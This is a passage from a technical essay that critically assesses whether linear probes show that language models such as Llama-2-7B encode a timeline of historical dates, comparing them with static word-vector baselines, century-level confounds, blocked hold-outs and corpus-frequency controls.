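Barenholtz tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B and left out the artworks and headlines. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe on the 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.835, 0.26 above the best averaged vectors, and its extra accuracy could have a different source. On the other hand, averaging ignores word order and gives an ambiguous word one vector for all its meanings, so the baseline probably understates how much word associations can predict.

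### A vector for each person

Averaged word vectors are the same for Francis Bacon the philosopher and Francis Bacon the painter, who died more than 350 years apart. Wikipedia2Vec avoids this problem by learning a vector for each Wikipedia article. Its training combines three tasks, all based on the formula above:

- Predict the words near each word.
- Predict the words around each link to an article.
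- Predict which other articles an article links to or receives links from.

The result is still a static vector, but it represents a person rather than the words in a name. The links could be especially useful for dates. Runge and Hovy (2020), in *Exploring Neural Entity Representations for Semantic Information*, trained classifiers on several kinds of vector to predict a person's century of birth (five options) and decade of birth (20 options). The scores below are F1 percentages, and chance is about 20 for centuries and 5 for decades.

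| Source of the person's vector | Century | Decade |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in a database, such as types and family relations | 44.3 | 13.7 |
| Word2Vec, averaged over the start of the Wikipedia page | 57.0 | 20.8 |
| Words around mentions of the person | 62.4 | 20.9 |
| Wikipedia2Vec: words around links, and the links themselves | 89.4 | 37.4 |
| BERT-large, run on the start of the Wikipedia page | 91.7 | 48.8 |

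Runge and Hovy suggest that the links used by Wikipedia2Vec connect people to their contemporaries, which narrows down the date. BERT scores higher, but the start of a biography often states the year of birth, which makes that score less impressive.

Barenholtz found Wikipedia2Vec vectors for 63% of the historical figures and rescored every method on the 4,707 test people who had one. These people were easier for all the methods, so every score rose.

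| Input to the probe | R² | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec's word vectors, averaged | 0.65 | 150 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.74 | 124 |
| Wikipedia2Vec's vector for the person | 0.80 | 109 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.82 | 84 |

The second and fourth rows come from the same training run on the same text, so the rise from 0.65 to 0.80 comes from having a vector for the person. The person vectors and Llama have about the same R² (the 95% interval for the difference is −0.04 to 0.05), but Llama's median error is 25 years smaller. Llama must make a few large errors that remove most of this advantage in R², which squares the errors.

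Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison favors the person vectors. Each vector already represents a specific person, while Llama has to infer the person's identity from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the dataset. Barenholtz calls the result an existence proof that fixed associations can reproduce most of the probe's performance once the person's identity is known.

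Wikipedia's articles about individual years list notable deaths and link to the people. If the article "1996" links to "Carl Sagan", Wikipedia2Vec's training pushes the vector for Sagan to predict "1996". The date information in that vector might then come partly from the year itself, and not only from associations with planets, television and other scientists. Barenholtz's comparison doesn't separate these sources. Both are associations learned from text, but an association with "1996" is much closer to a stored date.

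### Removing what static vectors predict

Similar scores don't show that two probes use the same information. Barenholtz therefore tried to remove from the activations everything that static vectors can predict. Let *A* be the table of activations, with one row per person, and *S* the table of averaged word vectors for the same people. Ridge regression on the training names finds the matrix *B* that best predicts *A* from *S*, and subtracting the prediction leaves a residual:

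$$E = A - SB$$

A new probe then predicts the year of death from *E*. R² fell from 0.78 to between 0.29 and 0.33 for Llama-2-7B, and from 0.70 to between 0.21 and 0.25 for Pythia-2.8B, depending on which word vectors Barenholtz used. The subtraction removed at most a third of the variance in the activations but lowered the probe's R² by more than half.

The test has two null controls. Removing that much variance might damage any probe, so the first control removes random directions that account for the same share of variance. The regression itself might also do damage, so the second control repeats the procedure with the static vectors assigned to the wrong people. R² hardly changed in either case.

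These controls show that the drop depends on the static vectors and on matching them to the right people. They don't show that Llama's activations contain only word associations. In ordinary least squares, the residual *E* is uncorrelated with *S*, so it cannot predict any part of the dates that *S* predicts. This gives an exact relation for the fitted scores:

$$R^2(E) = R^2(A \text{ and } S \text{ together}) - R^2(S)$$

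Barenholtz also ran the probe on the activations and static vectors together, which raised R² by at most 0.01. With GloVe's score of 0.50, the formula gives about 0.28 for Llama and 0.21 for Pythia. The measured values are close to these, although the formula is only approximate under ridge regression and held-out scoring. Most of the drop therefore follows from GloVe predicting half the variance in dates.

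Even if a model encoded every date perfectly and computed dates without using word associations, its R² would also fall, from 1.00 to 0.50, after removing everything GloVe predicts.

A third control would show this by replacing the static vectors with a single column containing each person's true year plus enough random noise to lower the column's R² to 0.50. If the errors are normally distributed and the noise is unrelated to the probe's errors, the activations and the column together would have an R² of about 0.82. Removing what the column predicts would then lower Llama's R² from 0.78 to about 0.32. That is within the range Barenholtz found for static vectors, even though the column contains no words.

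The combined probe is more informative. The noisy column would raise Llama's score by about 0.04, but the static vectors raise it by at most 0.01. So nearly all the date information in the static vectors is also available in the activations. This shared information may be little more than each person's century, and Barenholtz notes that the residual test cannot determine whether it is.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, had proposed using a combined probe as the standard comparison with a baseline. Their measure is

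$$\text{score}([B; \phi]) - \text{score}([B; 0])$$

where *B* is now the baseline vector, φ is the activation, and the zeros fill the activation's place in the second probe. Simply subtracting the baseline's score from the activation's score would penalise a model for dropping something that the baseline contains. Suppose that an activation encoded how a person's date differs from what the name suggests, and nothing else. A probe on the activation alone might do worse than the baseline, but the combined probe would be excellent.

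For parts of speech in the language model ELMo, the first layer's advantage over the second was 0.04 bits by simple subtraction but only 0.01 or 0.02 by conditional probing, depending on the tag set. Much of the second layer's apparent loss was information about word identity. For dates in Llama-2-7B, the two methods agree at about 0.28, because adding GloVe to the activations changes almost nothing.

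### Why years form a curve

The baseline shows that word statistics contain dates, but not why a linear probe can read them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer an explanation. It starts with words for years, such as "1776". Let $P_i$ be how often word *i* occurs and $P_{ij}$ how often *i* and *j* occur near each other. They assume that, once we allow for how common each word is, only the gap between the two years matters:

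$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j} \approx C(|x_i - x_j|), \qquad C(\Delta) = e^{-\Delta/\sigma}$$

Here $x_i$ is the year and σ sets how quickly the association fades. The left side is positive when two words occur together more often than chance. Earlier work had shown that Word2Vec's training approximately makes the dot product of two word vectors equal to this quantity. The squared distance between the vectors for two years is then

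$$\|v_i - v_j\|^2 = 2 - 2e^{-|x_i - x_j|/\sigma}$$

If σ is 50 years, the squared distance is 0.36 for dates 10 years apart, 1.26 for 50 and 1.96 for 200, and it never exceeds 2. If the dates lay on a straight line, the squared distance would keep growing with the square of the gap, so they must lie along a curve that keeps bending into new dimensions.

A linear probe can still read the date from this curve. Karkada and colleagues prove that its principal components are waves over time. If we rescale the years to run from −1 to 1, the components are sin(k₁x), cos(k₂x), sin(k₃x) and so on. Each wave is faster than the last and accounts for less of the variance. The probe takes a weighted sum of the waves, and a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. In the simplest case, where every wave completes a whole number of cycles, the sum is the Fourier series

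$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \frac{\sin 2\pi x}{2} + \frac{\sin 3\pi x}{3} - \dots\right)$$

With the first *N* sine waves, the best linear probe has

$$R^2 = \frac{6}{\pi^2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{N^2}\right)$$

which is 0.61 for one wave, 0.76 for two and 0.94 for ten. Historical time has a beginning and an end, which makes the probe's task easier. The slowest wave then completes between half a cycle and a whole one. If associations fade slowly compared with the period studied, it is close to half a cycle, rises steadily from the first year to the last, and has an R² of 0.99 by itself.

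This would help explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's rank correlations rose so early as they added principal components, because a slow wave alone can put most people in order.

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on 25,000 word vectors that they trained on English Wikipedia. For years from 1700 to 2020, the association between two years faded roughly exponentially with the gap between them, and the components looked like the predicted waves. Kinks appeared at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. The predicted sizes of the waves were usually off by a common factor, since the real statistics violate one of the theory's simplifying assumptions. In a separate test on 1900 to 2020, linear probes trained on 60 random years recovered the other years, and their error fell as they used more components. Near 60 components, ordinary least squares overfitted and the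 error jumped, but a ridge penalty prevented this.

In the language model Gemma 2 2B, activations for prompts such as "In the year 1776" formed a curve similar to the one from word statistics. Years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, also had similar activations, because the model's tokenizer splits years into single digits. The same activations therefore contained both the curve and information about the digits of the written date.

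Names need an extra step, because two people from the same period may never appear in the same sentence. Karkada and colleagues provide one with a model of seasonal words. Each word *i* has a time of year $t_i$ at which it is most common, and its probability at time *t* is

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big)$$

where *g* is highest at zero and falls off on either side. "Ski" peaks in winter and "beach" in summer. Averaging over the year shows that the association between any two words depends only on the gap between their peaks. So the assumption about gaps follows from the fact that many words share an underlying time.

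To test this, they erased the direct evidence by setting the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance, then computed new word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out "May", which is also a verb). The order also appeared in vectors built from only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, but not when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. The order survived the erasure because thousands of words vary with the seasons, and erasing 144 entries in a huge table barely changes the main patterns.

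Karkada and colleagues ran this test only on months, not years or names. If the same model applies to people, the word "Sagan" would peak in the decades that writers associate with him. This would give a rough date, but one that reflects his career more than his death. Haydn and Mozart both worked in Vienna in the 1780s, so association alone would put them close together, although Mozart died 18 years earlier. An equivalent test for names would remove every co-occurrence of a person and a year, retrain the vectors, and measure how well a probe could still date people. The result would show how much Wikipedia2Vec's score of 0.80 depends on direct links between people and years.

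## Century membership mistaken for a timeline

A language model could place people in roughly the right period without having a timeline. Gurnee and Tegmark raised the geographic version of this objection to their own probes. They expected a language model to have a separate feature for each country, meaning a direction in its activations that marks a place as being in Peru, for example. A latitude probe can weight each feature by the country's latitude, which puts every place at the centre of its country. In that case the activations contain only country membership, and the probe has learned the countries' latitudes from its training labels.

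### Centuries as separate features

The same argument works for dates. Suppose that the activation for a person who died in century *c* is

$$a = v_c + r$$

where $v_c$ is a vector for the century and *r* is everything else about the person. Suppose also that the century vectors are at right angles to one another and to *r*. If $m_c$ is the average year of death in century *c*, the weights

$$w = \sum_c \frac{m_c}{\|v_c\|^2}\,v_c$$

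give the prediction $w^\top a = m_c$. Dante died in 1321, but this probe would predict about 1350 for him and for everyone else who died in the 1300s.

The order of the centuries comes entirely from the years $m_c$ in the training labels. If a researcher swapped the years for the 1300s and the 1700s, the probe would fit just as well. A control task could therefore assign each century one random year. A probe should learn the random years about as easily as the real ones if each century has a separate feature, but less easily if neighbouring centuries have similar activations.

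### What the century alone can score

The share of the variance in dates that lies between centuries is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\bar{y}_c - \bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of people in century *c*, $\bar{y}_c$ is their average year of death and $\bar{y}$ is the average for everyone. For Gurnee and Tegmark's historical figures, Barenholtz found a share of 0.996.

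Barenholtz compared the probes with a group-mean oracle, which is given each person's true century and predicts the average death year for that century in the training data. (Predictor A in the example with four people was much like this.) The oracle's R² rounded to 1.00, and predicting every death year exactly could raise it by only 0.004.

On this dataset, almost any gain in R² therefore comes from placing people in or nearer to the right century. A high score doesn't require even that much precision. An oracle given only whether each person died before 500, between 500 and 1400, or after 1400 has an R² of 0.80, slightly above the Llama-2-7B probe's 0.78.

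The oracle also shows that Llama's activations don't contain a clean label for each person's century. A probe that could read such labels would score about 1.00, with a median error of around 25 years. The Llama-2-7B probe has a median error of 95 years, so it often misses the century.

### Order within a century

To measure how well the predictions ordered people within a century, Barenholtz subtracted each century's average from the predictions and from the true dates, then correlated what was left. The oracle scores zero on this correlation because it predicts the same year for everyone in a century. Llama-2-7B scored 0.12, the highest of the models and word vectors that Barenholtz tested on the full set. Barenholtz concludes that none of them orders people meaningfully within a century.

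That is right as a description of the predictions, but a low correlation doesn't show that the model has century features instead of a timeline. Suppose that a probe reads a smooth timeline with a lot of random error. Each prediction is then the true year, pulled somewhat towards the mean, plus scatter that has nothing to do with the year. The expected within-century correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{R^2(1-\eta^2)}{R^2(1-\eta^2) + 1 - R^2}}$$

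With an R² of 0.78 and a between-century share of 0.996, this comes to 0.12, the value Barenholtz measured. An R² of 0.78 leaves a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 210 years, which hides most of the order within any single century.

The same calculation works for places, with countries as the groups. The between-country share is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude.

| Target | Input to the probe | R² | Expected *r* from a noisy timeline or map | Measured *r* |
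|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of death | GloVe | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| | Pythia-2.8B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Latitude | GloVe | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| | Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Longitude | GloVe | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| | Pythia-2.8B | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

For dates, the measured correlations closely match those a noisy timeline would produce. Llama's correlation of 0.12 is about ten times the standard error for a sample of 7,316 people, so the probe must be using information besides century labels. That information could still be membership in groups with different boundaries, such as dynasties or artistic movements.

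Places give the opposite result. Llama orders places within a country better than it orders people within a century, but not as well as an evenly noisy map would. Country features would explain the shortfall, because they pull each place's predicted location towards the middle of its country. The comparison is rough because it assumes errors are about equally large everywhere.

Barenholtz also replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the person's true century, which raised Llama's R² for year of death from 0.78 to 0.94. Averaging over everyone in a century cancels random error whatever its source, and grouping people by their true century adds information that the probe didn't have. Predictions based on a noisy timeline would also improve, to about 0.95, so the increase doesn't show that the probe's useful information is all at the level of centuries.

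Similarity comparisons have the same weakness. Liétard and colleagues found that the Word2Vec vectors of two cities in the same country had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.24 for cities in different countries. Cities in the same country are usually closer together, so vectors that varied smoothly with location would produce this gap too.

### Removing the century from the activations

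Barenholtz repeated the subtraction test with a code for each person's century instead of the word vectors. This amounts to subtracting the average activation for that century. The subtraction removed less than 4% of the variance in the activations, but a new probe trained on the remainder had an R² of 0.00 for year of death.

As with the word vectors, R² would drop even if the model encoded every year perfectly. Suppose the activation contains the exact year along one direction. After the subtraction, only the year's distance from its century's average remains. Someone who died in 1321 and someone who died in 1821 would both be at about −29, so no linear probe could tell them apart. The highest possible R² is then 0.004, the fraction of the variance that lies within centuries.

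The within-group correlations are more useful, because the new probe no longer has to sort people into centuries and can concentrate on finer order:

| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, year of death | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B, latitude | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Llama-2-7B, longitude | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Pythia-2.8B, year of death | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Pythia-2.8B, latitude | 0.20 | 0.47 |
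| Pythia-2.8B, longitude | 0.12 | 0.49 |

For places, the activations clearly contain order within countries. The original probe mostly missed it because its score depended far more on getting the country right. For dates, the new probe found hardly more than the original did. Its penalty may have been too heavy, since leave-one-out tuning favours a heavy penalty when almost none of the target is predictable. Even so, 0.13 is weak evidence that the activations encode dates more finely than by century.

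Barenholtz then removed whatever averaged word vectors could predict beyond the century. The correlation for dates fell to 0.03 for Llama and 0.00 for Pythia, while removing random directions with the same share of variance left it at 0.13 for Llama and 0.09 for Pythia. The models' weak ordering of dates within centuries therefore overlaps heavily with word associations, perhaps including fashions in first names.

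The order within countries may also come from smaller groups. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, found that a linear probe on Llama-2-7B could approximately separate many of the states in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset of American places. A probe could use these state features to order places within the United States, just as it could use country features to map the world.

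### Leaving out a whole group

A random split leaves people from every century in the training set, so a probe can learn the year that goes with each century. A blocked hold-out avoids this by keeping a whole range or group out of training. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, 2017), a review of methods in ecology, recommends blocking wherever data have such structure, even if the model's errors show no visible correlation.

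Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan tested their proficiency probes on a random split and on whole collections of essays left out of training. Average agreement with the true levels was 0.587 on the random split and 0.379 on the left-out collections. The nine collections differ in language, topic and rating method, so a probe could have scored well on the random split by learning which levels were common in each collection.

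Gurnee and Tegmark left out one group at a time and measured the *proximity error*, which is the share of all items whose predictions fall closer to the correct point than the item's own prediction does. Random predictions score 0.5 and perfect ones score 0. These are the averages for Llama-2-7B:

| Dataset | Group left out | Group in training | Group left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | Century | 0.129 | 0.133 |
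| Artworks | Decade | 0.147 | 0.158 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.258 | 0.264 |
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.170 |
| US places | State | 0.144 | 0.192 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.331 | 0.473 |

The error for figures also rose by only 0.004 in the 70-billion-parameter model, from 0.115 to 0.119.

If each century had its own separate feature, leaving one century out of training would increase the error much more. The missing century's vector would not appear in the training data, so the ridge penalty would leave the probe's weight on it at zero. The probe would then predict the overall mean, roughly 1420, for everyone from that century. For someone who died in 1950, more than half of the predictions for other people would be closer to 1950. Averaged over centuries, the proximity error would be around 0.4.

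The measured 0.133 is therefore good evidence against separate features for dates. For countries, the error more than doubles, which again suggests that group features matter more for places. When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions for the missing countries, the probe had put them in the right direction relative to other places, but not in the right position. They took this as weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

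They also noted that the result doesn't rule out a hierarchy of group features that cross country or decade boundaries. For example, a feature for Tudor England covers deaths before and after 1500. If the training data included no deaths from the 1500s, the probe could learn the feature's weight from people who died in the 1490s and the early 1600s, and then place those who died in the 1500s between them.

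### Why the other hold-out looks so much worse

Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with nearly equal numbers of people and left out one period at a time. R² for Llama-2-7B, pooled over all five sets of predictions, fell from 0.78 to 0.19. Pythia's fell to 0.11 and GloVe's to −0.11.

The median errors for each period explain most of the apparent conflict with Gurnee and Tegmark. The last column is a rough estimate of the error from always guessing the mean of the training data.

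| Period left out | Llama-2-7B (years) | GloVe (years) | Guessing the mean (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to 1150 | 509 | 644 | 750 |
| 1151 to 1385 | 133 | 174 | 190 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 108 | 156 | 90 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 97 | 183 | 360 |
| 1815 to 2021 | 337 | 398 | 630 |

Under a random split, Llama's median error was 101 years across all periods. In the three middle periods, the error was not much higher even with gaps of more than 200 years in the training data. The low pooled R² comes mostly from the first and last periods, which account for about nine-tenths of the sum of Llama's five squared median errors.

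For the end periods, the probe has to extrapolate beyond every date in its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes had to do this for only two of about thirty centuries. Probes often fail at this even when the input states the number. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained probes to decode integers between −500 and 500 from word embeddings and from models such as BERT. The probes were accurate on held-out integers in that range but failed on larger ones. With BERT, the predictions usually stayed near the highest training value.

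Ridge regression adds to the problem because it pulls uncertain predictions towards the training mean. This alone would date people from the latest period about 150 years too early. Llama's median error was more than twice as large, so the probe must also be missing something specific to modern people. That might be new vocabulary, such as words about film and aviation. The shape of the model's date representation could also contribute. The curve that Karkada and colleagues derived keeps bending into new dimensions, and training gives a probe no basis for weighting dimensions that matter only in a period missing from the training data.

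The two studies also use different measures. R² squares errors in years, so errors of 500 years for ancient people dominate it. Proximity error counts people, and few people in the dataset died before 1000. An error of 70 years in the modern period can therefore raise proximity error as much as an error of several centuries in antiquity. About twenty of the thirty centuries are before 1000, so if each century counts equally in the average, the 0.133 mostly reflects a period in which large errors in years add little to proximity error. The increase of 0.004 could correspond to a considerable increase in years.

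Together, the results suggest that Llama's activations change gradually enough over time for a probe to bridge a gap of two centuries. The clearest case is 1600 to 1814, where the median error was 97 years, compared with about 360 for guessing the mean. The result for 1386 to 1599 doesn't support this conclusion, because a constant guess would do at least as well. A probe can also bridge a gap without a language model, since GloVe's error for 1600 to 1814 was about half that of guessing the mean. Neither study shows that Llama encodes dates more precisely than to within about a century, or that its ordering of dates continues in a straight line beyond the training dates.

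### Overlapping periods and a smooth curve

Group features can produce gradual change if the groups overlap. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected that the model represents each item as a mixture of its nearest reference points, at several scales. Someone who died in 1590 might then be represented as partly "late sixteenth century" and partly "early seventeenth century". As the date changes, the mixture changes smoothly and the activation follows a curve.

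Modell found both patterns in the same activations. Modell's method finds the smooth functions of the year that a linear probe can predict best, rather than training a probe to predict the year itself. For 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, the most predictable function in the middle of Llama-2-7B was close to the year itself. The first five functions traced a curve, and after Modell rotated them, they approximately separated the decades. On held-out works, the R² for the five rotated functions ranged from 0.34 to 0.44.

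A probe's ability to pick out a decade is poor evidence that the decade has a separate feature, because a probe could also do this if the years lay on a curve that bends through several dimensions. The method also biases the result towards a smooth curve with distinct periods. Its penalty on abrupt changes smooths the curve, and its rotation favours functions that are close to zero for most years, which makes periods stand out.

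### Different kinds of people and works

A date probe might also add up separate directions for different kinds of items, such as one for songs and another for films. Gurnee and Tegmark's hold-outs of a whole kind of item also test this. For historical figures, the 7B model's proximity error rose from 0.164 to 0.168, and the 70B model's stayed at 0.149. For artworks, the error rose much more, from 0.224 to 0.305 in the 7B model and from 0.159 to 0.271 in the 70B model.

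The result for figures suggests that the directions the probe uses are common to different kinds of people. It doesn't distinguish century features from a timeline, because a feature for the sixteenth century could apply to both painters and popes.

### A hold-out that would decide

A better test would leave out windows of 100, 200 and 400 years from the middle of the range, such as 1400 to 1800, so that the probe never has to extrapolate. It would use the same number of training names for every width and shift the windows so that their edges don't always fall at the turn of a century. The most informative measure would be the slope of predicted year against true year inside the missing window, compared with the slope for the same people under a random split.

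- With separate century features, the slope would be close to zero, because the probe would have no weights for the missing centuries.
- With overlapping periods, people near the edges of the window would resemble those just outside it. The slope would hold up in narrow windows and flatten in the middle of wide ones, and the width at which it flattened would show how far the periods overlap.
- With a straight timeline, the slope would stay about the same at every width.

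Wide windows matter because the predictions are noisy. If Llama-2-7B had a straight timeline and its current error, the correlation between predicted and true years would be about 0.12 in a 100-year window and about 0.43 in a 400-year window. Running the test on averaged word vectors as well would show whether the language model bridges wider gaps than word associations do.

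## Corpus frequency, shared names and memorised items

Even holding out wide windows of dates can't rule out every alternative to a timeline. Suppose the number of mentions in text rises steadily from ancient people to recent ones. A probe that detected only how familiar a name is to the language model could then predict dates across a held-out gap of four centuries, because familiarity would rise smoothly across the gap.

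Frequency is a confound for a date probe if how often people appear in the training text correlates with when they died. The probe can then predict the year from familiarity, which undermines the claim that it reads a date. Frequency is a moderator if it only makes some people easier to date, which limits the people to whom the claim applies. For example, a model has probably learned more about Cleopatra than about one of her minor officials, so the probe may make a smaller error for Cleopatra, but fame alone doesn't place her in 30 BC.

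Language models seem to represent familiarity. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found directions in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B that separate well-known entities from ones the model doesn't recognise. The "unknown" directions also responded more to titles of songs released after the model's training data ended. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) cites earlier evidence that names that appear often in training text tend to produce longer activation vectors. A date probe could use either signal if familiarity and date were related in the probe's training set.

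### How a dataset selects famous people

The way researchers build a dataset can create such a relation. Gurnee and Tegmark's limit of 350 people per decade excludes few people from early periods. The block sizes Barenholtz reports imply about 33 people per decade before 1150, about 310 from 1151 to 1385, and about 347 from 1386 to 1814. The dataset therefore includes nearly everyone available from antiquity, however obscure, but only the most famous people from recent centuries. If the source listed 7,000 people who died in the 1890s, the limit would keep the most famous 5%.

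This selection could make the later people in the dataset more famous on average. But surviving records also favour famous people, which raises the average fame of people from antiquity, so the overall relation between date and fame is hard to guess without counting mentions. Wikidata entry numbers are an uncertain measure of fame because they roughly follow the order in which people created the entries, not how often books and websites mention each person.

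Artworks had to pass a threshold of 5,000 page views from 2018 to 2020. A song from 1955 could pass only if it was still popular over sixty years later, while a film from 2019 could pass because it was new. The old works are therefore more likely to be classics. The threshold also removes works that the models probably know little about, so the R² of 0.885 for Llama-2-70B applies only to well-known works.

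### Which mentions to count

Page views are convenient, but they are a rough substitute for counts in the training data. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted names in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models. From 5,000 random entities of each type, they kept the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent. These are the rank correlations between the counts and Wikipedia page views:

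| Entities | People | Artworks |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 200 most frequent | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 200 least frequent | 0.00 | 0.14 |

The correlations in the first row look strong because the sample contains only the two extremes. If page views separated the two groups perfectly but gave no information about order within them, the correlation would still be 0.75. Page views can separate famous works from obscure ones, but they would be a poor control for frequency among works that have all passed a page-view threshold.

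A name's count in the corpus can include mentions of different people, as when a search for "Francis Bacon" finds both the philosopher and the painter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how well language models recognise computer science researchers. After controlling for citations, the models recognised 22.6% of those with common East Asian names and 44.6% of those with uniquely spelled names. A common name may therefore have a high count even though the model has learned little about a given person with that name.

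The number of mentions also matters less for dates than whether those mentions include the date. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compared questions about the names of institutions and places with questions about their founding or opening years. It measured fame by the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the subject:

| Language editions | Names recalled | Years recalled |
|---|---|---|
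| 1–5 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 6–15 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 16 or more | 0.73 | 0.47 |

Recall of names kept rising with fame, but recall of years did not. The most famous group has only 39 questions, so the fall in year recall from 0.53 to 0.47 may be noise. The proposed explanation is that every mention of a famous bridge reinforces its name, while few mentions give its opening year. For a date probe, a better count would be how often a person's name appears near their year of death.

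Years also differ in frequency. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted phrases of the form "In 1987" in the training data of the OLMo2 models, for years from 1900 to 2100. They preferred these to counts of all four-digit numbers, many of which are not years. The most common year was 2008 in the first stage of training, 2010 in the second, and 2023 in the data for instruction tuning. If the counts rise towards 2008 and fall afterwards, a researcher probing written years can control for frequency by pairing years on opposite sides of the peak that have equal counts. A probe that detected only frequency would predict the same date for both years in a pair.

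Raw frequency probably doesn't explain the curve of years in static word vectors, because the theory of Karkada and colleagues already allows for how common each year is.

### Controlling for frequency

The simplest control is to predict the year of death from corpus frequency alone, using the same people and the same split as the probe. The logarithm of the count is a sensible input because counts vary by factors of thousands. The regression should be able to fit a curve, in case frequency rises and then falls over the years.

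If frequency does predict the year, partial correlation estimates how much of the probe's success remains. Let *p* be the probe's prediction, *y* the true year and *f* the frequency. Then

$$r_{py\cdot f} = \frac{r_{py} - r_{pf}\,r_{yf}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{pf}^2)(1-r_{yf}^2)}}$$

This is the correlation between the predictions and the years after subtracting from each what a straight line on frequency predicts. Suppose that the predictions correlate with the years at 0.6, frequency with the years at 0.5, and the predictions with frequency at 0.7. The result is

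$$\frac{0.6 - 0.7 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{(1-0.49)(1-0.25)}} = \frac{0.25}{0.618} \approx 0.40$$

In this example, frequency alone would explain 25% of the variance in years, and adding the probe would raise that to about 37%, so the probe still carries information about the year that frequency doesn't.

The formula also limits what frequency could explain. The partial correlation is zero only when $r_{py} = r_{pf}\,r_{yf}$. No correlation exceeds 1, so frequency must correlate with the year at least as strongly as the probe does to explain the whole result. For Llama-2-7B, frequency alone would need an R² of about 0.78 for year of death, which is implausible in a dataset with famous people from every period. Frequency could still contribute to the score, and it could more plausibly explain the whole result for a weaker probe.

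Measurement error makes this control too lenient. Suppose the correlations in the example hold for true frequency, but the researcher has only page views, which correlate with true frequency at 0.6. If the errors are unrelated to everything else, the correlations of 0.5 and 0.7 shrink to 0.30 and 0.42, and the partial correlation is about 0.55 instead of 0.40.

A researcher can also control for too much. The year of a person's death can reach the model only through text, so some properties of that text lie on the causal path from the true year to the probe's prediction. One is the average year that writers mention near the person's name. Suppose this average correlates at 0.9 with both the true year and the prediction, and the prediction depends on the true year only through it. The prediction then correlates with the true year at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but the partial correlation controlling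 for the average is zero, even if the model has turned the text into an excellent timeline. Controlling for a person's total number of mentions is more reasonable, because that number doesn't specify a date.

Partial correlation gives a single number for the whole dataset, so it can't reveal a moderator. To check for one, a researcher can group people whose names have similar frequencies and score each group separately. If frequency is only a moderator, the probe should work in every group but make smaller errors for frequent names. If the probe mainly reads familiarity, its predictions should lose most of their relation to the year within each group. The scores should include the size of the errors, measured in years, because R² also depends on how widely each group's dates are spread.

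A stricter control is to match each person from an early period with someone from a later period who has nearly the same count, then train and test the probe on these pairs. Frequency then barely predicts the date, even in the training data, so learning to use it would not improve the probe's predictions.

### People without an entity vector

Barenholtz's results contain a rough comparison by fame. About 37% of the historical figures have no vector of their own in Wikipedia2Vec, probably because English Wikipedia had little or nothing about them in 2018. Barenholtz trained each probe on all the figures, then scored those with and without a vector separately. For Llama-2-7B, R² was 0.82 for figures with a vector and 0.68 for those without.

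Barenholtz notes that part of this drop is mechanical, because the dates of the people without a vector are less spread out (a standard deviation of 396 years against 482). Converting the scores to typical errors shows how large that part is:

| Input to the probe | R², with / without | Typical error in years, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 0.53 / 0.40 | 330 / 310 |
| fastText, averaged | 0.61 / 0.47 | 300 / 290 |
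| Pythia-2.8B | 0.73 / 0.60 | 250 / 250 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.82 / 0.68 | 200 / 220 |

R² fell by a similar amount for all four models, but only Llama's errors grew. If Llama's errors had stayed the same size, its R² would still have fallen to about 0.73. The rest of the drop may be because Llama has learned more about particular people than the other three models have, so its accuracy falls more when a person is obscure.

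The comparison shows that Llama's probe is somewhat less accurate for people who are probably less famous, which suggests that fame moderates the probe's accuracy. It doesn't show that fame is a confound, because it doesn't test whether fame predicts the year of death.

### Frequency and linear representations

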